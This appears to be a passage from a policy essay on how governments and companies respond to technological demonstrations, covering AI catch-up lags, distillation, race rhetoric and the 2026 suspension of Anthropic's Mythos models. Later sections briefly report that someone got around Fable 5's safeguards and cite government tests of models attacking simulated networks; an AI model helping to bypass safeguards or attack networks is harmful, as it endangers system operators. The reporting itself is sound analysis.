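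The American government, which is not a rival of Anthropic or OpenAI, was preparing for foreign rivals, who the NSA said were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. But foreign governments could also learn from the warning to defenders. Like Wiener's codebreaker, they now know that there is something to find, in this case a weakness in some widely used encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weakness was not in the new standards, while Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, singled out two older families, RSA and elliptic curves. Those hints narrow the search, which makes them an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The alternative was to leave everybody using the vulnerable methods, and the companies argue that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

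### Why some milestones stay quiet

A good explanation of silence should hold for the quiet cases and fail for the ones that provoked rivals.

The lack of a visible product is a good explanation for why GPT-3 moved few rivals, since it drew far less attention than ChatGPT. But it fits other cases poorly, because nobody could buy Sputnik or AlphaGo and both prompted rivals to act. Visibility in general is not a much better explanation, because Deep Blue and Watson had enormous audiences and still moved few rivals.

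National humiliation probably matters to governments. South Korea announced a fund of about $860 million for AI two days after AlphaGo beat its champion. But Russia did not start a programme to catch up after an American company beat Kasparov, a Russian, in New York at chess, which the Soviet Union had treated as proof of its superiority. The explanation hardly applies to companies, since Google and OpenAI are both American.

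Deep Blue had no clear military or commercial use, and neither does the Riemann proof in itself. The best support for this explanation is the contrast between that proof and the encryption warning, because similar abilities produced both within weeks of each other. AlexNet counts against it, because armed forces had an obvious use for software that could recognise objects in photographs, yet the Pentagon took years to set up Project Maven. AlphaFold 2 also counts against it, because it had plain commercial value but caused little alarm.

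High cost can explain why few organisations copied GPT-3, which took several million dollars of computing to train, but not why governments ignored AlexNet, which needed two graphics cards. And Congress paid for Apollo despite its high cost.

Doubt that the results would generalise could explain why few rivals responded to Deep Blue and Watson, and the doubters were largely right about both. This explanation fits GPT-3 poorly, because OpenAI had mainly demonstrated that the model could perform many different tasks. People now disagree about whether the ability shown by the Riemann proof will generalise. Williams says this ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. A government that agrees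 with Yudkowsky has a much stronger reason to respond.

Governments may not have responded in 1997 and 2012 because few had an official in charge of AI who could act. But by 2020 China had an AI coordinating office and the United States had a national commission on AI and security, and neither treated GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2 as an emergency. Having officials and plans already in place may speed up a response, as it did with encryption, but a government that is alarmed enough can create them, as Stalin's did after Hiroshima.

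A combination of these explanations fits the cases better than any one alone. Rivals seem to respond when someone with the power to spend expects to lose something specific soon. ChatGPT put Google's search business at risk, but GPT-3 did not. Baidu could lose the AlexNet researchers to Google within days, whereas no minister stood to lose anything by waiting. AlphaFold 2 gave most of its possible rivals a free tool. But this explanation was fitted to the same cases it explains, and "expects to lose something" is loose enough to cover almost any reaction after the fact. A fair test would be to predict how rivals will respond to the next few milestones.

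### Methods that spread without alarm

The methods behind several of these milestones nevertheless spread widely. Nearly all the leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks, and AlexNet's code was available for others to build on. GPT-2 and GPT-3 made very large language models a standard line of research in several countries. Laboratories around the world built on AlphaFold 2's published code. Deep Blue's special chips and Watson's elaborate scoring system spread much less, because other researchers found cheaper or more general ways to do the same work.

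All six milestones caused little alarm compared with Sputnik or ChatGPT, so differences in alarm can't explain why some methods spread and others didn't. Usefulness, price and publication are more likely explanations. A method can therefore reach many new actors without frightening any government, which is good evidence that the informational effect can operate with little of the motivational one. The motivational effect was still present to some degree, since Naver wanted a Korean product and Baker's laboratory wanted to catch up with DeepMind. The list also exaggerates how often such results spread, because AlexNet and GPT-3 are famous partly for how many people later built on them.

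This quiet spread also helped rivals respond to later demonstrations that alarmed them. Baidu, for example, could answer ChatGPT within months because its engineers did not have to start from nothing. By contrast, the encryption discoveries of 2026 changed the plans of several agencies and some of the world's largest companies within days, even though most cryptographers had not seen the method and could not have copied it.

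## How quickly rivals catch up, and what holds them back

The *catch-up lag* is how long a rival takes to match a capability after its first demonstration. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1, while nine and a half years passed before a chess program on an ordinary PC could do what Deep Blue had done. Famous cases are a poor guide to what is normal, but economists have also measured how more ordinary technologies spread.

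### How fast industrial secrets leak

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached competitors. Rivals usually learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked. If a product took three years to develop, competitors had typically heard of it by the time the work was half done.

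Rivals who know about a product still need substantial time and money to copy it. *Imitation Costs and Patents*, a 1981 study of 48 products, found that imitators took about 70 per cent as long as the original developers and spent about 65 per cent as much, so having an example to imitate lowered the cost by only about a third.

Citations give longer lags than the 1985 survey. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how old work usually is when others cite it, and finds that science takes 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another and technology 4.8 years. The survey measured when knowledge reached other firms, whereas a citation appears only after somebody has used the idea, written up the result and published it.

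### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

Language models spread faster than that. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It took 23 months for anyone to release the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, which Meta did with OPT-175B.

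DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, so outsiders saw the models from Huawei and Naver first and would have estimated the lag at about a year. Any estimate based on announcements can miss models that already exist but haven't been disclosed.

Cottier (2022) concludes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that access to compute was the main obstacle to developing models like GPT-3, followed by expertise. Most developers made small changes to published methods and did not release the resulting model. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) found that only well-funded companies and partnerships had succeeded, although the price was falling quickly. The central estimates for the final training runs are $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. Cottier also thinks that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the spread of similar models.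 If so, part of the lag arose because developers who could have started earlier had not yet decided to.

### One model, several lags

By 2026 most measurements of the gap between AI rivals compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so people often treat this gap as the one between China and the United States. Estimates differ even for a single model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

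yaroslavvb (2026) uses the simplest method in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, taking a model's score on a broad index of ability and finding the first date on which a closed model scored as high. Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack in many steps. NIST compared overall ability on its own set of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used four tests of long tasks such as programming and research.

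| Source | What it measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Broad index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| NIST | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Long jobs | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI's range is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

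The measured lag also depends on the statistical rule. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score and measures, for each day, how long it has been since the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. Between January and May 2026 this lag averaged four months. The rule is generous, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of resamplings of the test results. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was probably still the weaker model, but under this rule it could count as having caught up. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

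Who picks the tests can change the estimated gap even more. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. V4 matched models about two months old on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

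1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then rescales ability so that every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so the longer lag is probably more accurate. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and outsiders can't check its private tests, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

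In July 2026, observers disagreed more widely about how far Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, trailed the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought it had cut the American lead to a couple of weeks, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more and guessed six. In a 32-step simulated network attack run by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. These assessments don't all conflict, because a model can be close to the lead in general ability and well behind in hacking.

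Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures don't measure how long catching up would take. If the leader scores 80 and a rival scores 75, the rival might need three weeks or a year to gain the last five points.

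Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In newer results listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by 6 to 7 months in hacking in October 2026 and by about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and time how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. But the leaders were also releasing models more often. Dividing each lag by the average interval between their releases gives a different trend. (The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023 to that of Llama 3.1 in July 2024.)

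| Era | Time to catch up | Interval between leaders' releases | Lag in releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Followers now need fewer months to reach a given level, but they are still two or three releases behind when they get there. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Kimi K3, saying that "the months are denser now". A company defending its computers needs to know how many months it has before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best, while a company competing to sell the best model cares more about how many releases it is behind.

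In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between a backward-looking gap and a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap, which Epoch estimates at four months, is how long ago the leaders were about where the followers are now. The forward-looking gap is how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' present position. Epoch's average gap of 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a follower improving at OpenAI's pace would need that long to close it.

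All these measures count from a model's public release. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for one of Anthropic's 2026 models. Followers also delay their releases, but the leaders' private lead is probably longer than their public one.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using the history of weapons programmes and what designers told them, that designing a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge. Designers used computer simulations but needed judgement to know where a simulation was unreliable or whether a small change to a tested design was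 safe. They developed this judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues.

Later bomb programmes were not much quicker than the first, as they should have been if explicit knowledge were enough. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die with the designers, and the weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented.

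The countries that were slow to follow the Americans are weaker evidence for the importance of designers' know-how than they look, because they also had less money, fewer engineers and less uranium. Even after the last designer died, people would still know that a bomb works. Wiener put a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer about fifty per cent of the way to finding it, and anyone starting again would still have that advantage.

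AI developers need tacit knowledge too, such as how to tell whether a training run that is going badly will recover. Companies can get this knowledge by hiring people who have it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after allowing for the cost of living. A rival needs less tacit knowledge to use downloaded weights than to build a bomb from stolen plans, because the weights can be used at once.

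### Money and reorganisation

Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory* of how military innovations spread, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), puts more weight on institutions. In this theory, adopting an innovation requires money and organisational change. It takes less money if civilian industry already makes the equipment. Organisations change more easily if they are young, spend money on experiments and define their purpose broadly.

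High costs and the need to reorganise exclude different rivals. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but rich states could adopt them with fairly little reorganisation of their armed forces. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to recruit, train and justify itself in a new way. Older groups with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up, while many younger ones did.

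In this scheme, the main obstacle to training a leading AI model is money, while the obstacle to using one is more often organisation. Google had the money, the staff and a working chatbot in 2022, but still needed a shock before it changed its rules for releasing one. An army can download an open model overnight but may take years to work out which decisions to trust it with. Lags measured by test scores don't include the time it takes to put a model to use.

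### Chips and borrowed answers

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch. Given that difference, a lag of a few months is surprisingly short.

Epoch considers how a developer with few chips could keep up. It could invent better methods, but testing them takes compute, and the richest companies have made many of the most important discoveries. It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy its methods too, especially if its models are open. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to find out what works, even with what they learn from others.

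Training on a leading model's answers seems to help most. These answers replace data that a follower would otherwise have to collect or pay people to write. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that this training saves several times the compute but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage. Small models also learn less from it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved only 28.9 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, far fewer than R1.

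The practice is widespread in China. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

In November 2026 a new Commerce Department rule tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips, and American developers cracked down on distillation, the. training of models on another model's answers (The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*). The rule, which limits Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and tighter blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown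 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing.

If the Chinese lag now grows, that will be good evidence that chips and borrowed answers had kept it short. It won't show which mattered more, because both became scarcer in the same month. Moonshot's forecast is also about its own schedule, and a company that wants the rules relaxed has a reason to stress the damage they do.

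### Two factoring records in sixteen days

Rivals can catch up far sooner when the work is mostly software. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and researchers use a set of challenge numbers to judge how large that number must be. *New RSA number factored* (Cook) explains that RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits (862 bits), was the largest anyone had factored. Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020.

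The new record lasted 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September. Lu had used Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition.

The second record may have been a response to the first, but this is unproven. The two calculations finished 16 days apart, and those dates do not show when Weis began. By the usual estimate of how difficulty grows with size, the second number needed about two and a half times as much computing as the first. If preparing and running that calculation took more than 16 days, Weis had started before Lu finished. With coding agents and enough idle machines, it might have taken less time.

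Lu's result could not have taught Weis much about feasibility, because specialists already knew that enough computing power would factor numbers of this size, and the basic software was public. If Lu's record influenced Weis's, it more likely did so by making Weis hurry.

### When two discoveries coincide

Two people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), though some of the pairs match only loosely.

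Some simple arithmetic shows how easily such a coincidence can look like a response to a demonstration. Suppose two laboratories that know nothing of each other are each equally likely to finish on any day within a period of length L. The average gap between them is L/3, and the chance that the gap is shorter than g is

1 − (1 − g/L)².

Two laboratories working independently, each equally likely to finish at any time in the same year, will finish four months apart on average. Epoch's average lag for open models in early 2026 was also four months, so a lag of that length is not evidence that the followers learned anything from the leaders. Independent laboratories of equal strength would take turns at being first, but every leading model on Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain why the followers are behind, although having fewer chips would put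 them behind even if they copied nothing.

If the two RSA records were unrelated and could have come at any time since February 2020, the chance of their falling within 16 days of each other would be only about 1 per cent, which would make pure coincidence implausible. But if coding agents had become good enough for this work only in the previous three months, the chance would be about one in three. A new tool that both men had could explain the timing without either of them responding to the other.

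The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 raise the same difficulty. Several laboratories followed o1 within months, which Epoch cites as evidence of "four minute mile" effects, in which one success persuades others to put great effort into the same thing. Cloutier and colleagues likewise describe followers reverse-engineering the leader's work. But they also say that by mid-2024, before o1 came out, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computing power for each answer.

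Even the original four-minute mile is a doubtful example. Roger Bannister ran the first in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. But Landy had been running miles in about 4 minutes 2 seconds since 1952, so Bannister's run can explain at most the last few seconds of Landy's improvement.

The best check is often to compare the lag with the time the work takes. Epoch assumes that a new training run lasts about three months, even for a company that understands a rival's method on the day of its release. A company that matches the rival within four months therefore has at most one month left for experiments, data and testing. Unless it can do all that in a month, it must have begun before the demonstration, which can at most have changed how it finished.

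## How a demonstration is turned into a political race

Like companies that quickly match a rival's AI model, governments that respond quickly to a demonstration tend to use something already prepared. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in a 1984 study of the American federal government, which *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) summarises and updates.

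### From an event to a budget

Officials have to ignore most problems most of the time. Their attention jumps to one problem and soon moves on, but a workable proposal for major change takes years to develop, so it is too late to start writing one once everybody is worried about the problem. Kingdon therefore thought that major change happens only in a *policy window*, a short period in which officials are worried about a problem, a workable solution exists and they have a political motive to adopt it. *Policy entrepreneurs* develop a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

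A foreign demonstration has to get attention before it can change a budget. Sputnik got it easily. The New York Times mentioned the satellite in an average of eleven articles a day in October 1957, according to *Bad Idea*, a 2021 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Somebody then has to explain who is losing, and at what. *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015) describes two competing explanations. Edward Teller called Sputnik a defeat "worse than Pearl Harbor" and wanted many more nuclear weapons. More moderate scientists thought the satellite had left the military balance unchanged but was a warning about American science and education. Better measurements of the satellite could not have settled this argument, because it was a case of what Cairney calls *ambiguity*, in which people can understand the same problem in several ways, rather than *uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge.

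The third requirement is a ready-made proposal, such as the education bill Stewart McClure was trying to get through the Senate. Finally, someone who controls funding has to want it. Eisenhower sided with the moderates and made one of their leaders, James Killian, his science adviser, so Teller's explanation got less support from the White House.

Kingdon's theory helps explain why so many responses to demonstrations were already under way. The Army had its rocket before Sputnik, Chinese engineers were planning "AI 2.0" before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and Google had LaMDA before ChatGPT. If the theory is right, a government's first response depends heavily on which proposals were available, and may have little to do with what the rival demonstrated.

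The theory is also so flexible that it is easy to find a policy window behind any decision after the fact, and Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially. It also fits some governments better than others, since a leader like Stalin could pursue the atomic bomb without keeping the legislature interested.

### How "Sputnik moment" became a request for money

Scientists learned early that they could use Sputnik to get funding for projects unrelated to satellites. Wang recounts that Eisenhower's science advisers cited national prestige when they argued for a $100 million, two-mile particle accelerator at Stanford. By the 1980s the supposed threat had become economic. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, the historian Jonathan Zimmerman says that the fear of being "swallowed up politically" gave way to a fear of being swallowed up economically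 by countries such as Japan.

By 2008 people were calling for a "Sputnik moment" before any event had prompted one. Goldston, a policy specialist writing in *Nature* that year, described the call as a common refrain among those who wanted more money for research. Barack Obama's use of the phrase shows how little it depended on an event. In April 2009 he said there would be "no single Sputnik moment" to end American dependence on fossil fuels. But according to the US Department of Energy, his energy secretary, Steven Chu, announced one in November 2010, citing the success of China and other countries in clean energy. The American Meteorological Society noted that Chu's speech called for vastly expanded federal funding. Two months later Obama told Congress, "This is our generation's Sputnik moment."

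In 2021 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American military officer, said that a reported Chinese test of a hypersonic missile was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. Zakaria (2021), in *It's not a 'Sputnik moment'*, replied that the test had nothing in common with Sputnik and that the comparison fed a dangerous paranoia.

The phrase has a poor record of raising money by itself. Obama got a new energy research agency, but Wang judges the wider energy programme a mixed success, and laws to limit climate change stalled in Congress. Goldston points out that American spending on energy research rose after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, which were much closer to a real crisis, and then fell sharply when the price of oil did.

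More recently, many people compared DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik, yet Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* points out that President Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 56 per cent and the National Institutes of Health's by nearly 40 per cent. The proposal shows that officials can accept the comparison with Sputnik without accepting that the government should pay for more science. It doesn't show that the country was spending less on AI, because companies were paying for most AI development by then.

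### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the idea of an AI race could be dangerous whether or not anybody was racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their argument and adds that even a "mere narrative" of a race makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely. If two governments hear each other's politicians say their country must win, both may conclude that they have to hurry.

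Whether talk can have this effect depends on what the governments want. The table gives invented payoffs for a government that can race or hold back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

This government most wants both sides to hold back and least wants to hold back alone. If it thinks the rival will race with probability q, racing is worth 3 − q on average and holding back is worth 4 − 4q, so it races when q is above one third. A speech that raised q from 20 to 40 per cent would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

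If racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so no speech could make a difference. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build AI as capable as people, says that those who favour racing see the situation this way. It disputes their payoffs, arguing that the benefits of racing are overestimated and the dangers are large. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

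Talk of a race is politically useful in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use national security to justify weaker rules. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article says that some people who warn of a race have legitimate concerns, but that others want government contracts, looser rules or a return on their investments.

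But a politician who uses China to win an argument about regulation may not have changed anyone's mind about China. The reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the competition is real and that governments follow their interests. American and Chinese companies were competing for customers, chips and engineers before anybody called it a race. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said in June 2026 that drones and cybersecurity already used the most capable models, and that these would decide who won wars. A defence ministry that believes this has a reason to hurry even if nobody uses the word "race".

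The American government's behaviour in 2026 gives some support to this reply. The administration had promised to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, but that June it cut off access to two of the best American models and asked OpenAI to delay another. If slogans about winning had decided its policy, it would have wanted those models released quickly. But fear of China may have been one of its reasons for cutting off access, so the episode does not show that the idea of a race was unimportant.

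More worryingly, the language of a race may affect how much danger officials will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on people who make such decisions.

### What race messages do to public opinion

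The best available test used ordinary Americans. In a survey experiment published in 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning. It then randomly assigned some people to read a short news article. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes three versions:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
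- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. On average they weakly agreed with both. The article about staying ahead of China did little to change their answers. Only the version with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent.

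That result needs caution, because the version with Hawking gave the same warning about war and did not have the same effect. There were also six comparisons, one for each of the three articles on each of the two questions. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test about 26 per cent of the time. Because everyone had first read that a race was beginning, the experiment could not measure the effect of that idea.

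A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. The group asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The second time, 33 per cent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group calls a 14 per cent increase. It probably means 14 percentage points, from 19 per cent. The poll apparently had no comparison group, and people who hear the same question twice with a warning in between can easily guess which answer the pollster wants.

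Polls give very different impressions of how much Americans want to lead in AI depending on whether they mention a trade-off. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults, and only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise reports strong support for leadership. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when an April poll made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference, although a campaign by artists and other creative workers who want AI regulated paid for that survey.

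American voters therefore seem to like the idea of winning without being willing to give up much for it. Politicians may not know this, just as many in Washington overestimated the public's alarm after Sputnik.

### Using a shock to slow down

Policy windows can also help people who want restraint. Eisenhower used the alarm over Sputnik to bring scientists who favoured arms control into the White House, where Teller and his supporters had been influential. Wang credits this with starting serious negotiations on a nuclear test ban. The talks faltered in 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, but led to a partial ban in 1963. Eisenhower had worried about nuclear war and military spending well before Sputnik, so he too was using a new problem to pursue an existing aim.

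The most prominent recent example of restraint began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a preview of its model Claude Mythos to only a small group of technology and finance companies. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that week. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed that the American meeting was about cyber risks, and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

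Officials in April were responding to a capability, but their reasons in June are much harder to establish. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its consumer version, Fable 5, which Anthropic could do only by switching both models off for everybody. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had uncovered only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

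The warning had come from Amazon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks publicly defended the order by calling the bypass serious. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gives another reason for the order, from an anonymous source who said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as the legal website Just Security noted at the time.

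Two weeks later the government let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the administration's approach to fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. It also reports that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government had lifted the controls on Anthropic by 1 July but still had not explained them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

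### The same order, seen from Europe

The June order took access away from allies as well as rivals. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access, while some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept theirs. European politicians responded with calls to speed up. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who called the order a "wake-up call", and Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, who criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

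On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had already presented a package meant to attract €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and other technology over ten years. One law in the package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity. In Kingdon's terms, the order supplied attention and a story about who was losing, but the Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubted that Europe should try to match the largest American models, and said the fear of being left behind "plays into the hands" of the companies building them.

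| Government action in 2026 | What officials or reports gave as the reason |
|---|---|
| American and Canadian authorities warn banks, April | A capability: finding and exploiting software weaknesses |
| United States suspends foreign access to Anthropic's models, June | No official reason published; Sacks cited failed safeguards, and an anonymous source cited a suspected Chinese group |
| OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 at the government's request, June | Possible misuse by rivals' military intelligence |
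| European politicians call for their own AI, June | Dependence on an ally that could cut them off |
| NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to hurry to new encryption, December | A capability, and foreign states that were already storing encrypted messages |

None of these reasons was an accident that had already done serious harm. The clearest cases of restraint followed evidence that a model could damage the government's own banks and networks, and fear of rivals was another reason to limit access. The United States could accept this restraint because American companies already had the models. The restraint also limited who could use the models without stopping anyone from building better ones, and Anthropic introduced another model in September.

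A government without a leading model of its own had more reason to see the June order as a threat. European governments had learned that an ally could switch Mythos off, but almost nothing about how to build a model like it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that such control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.
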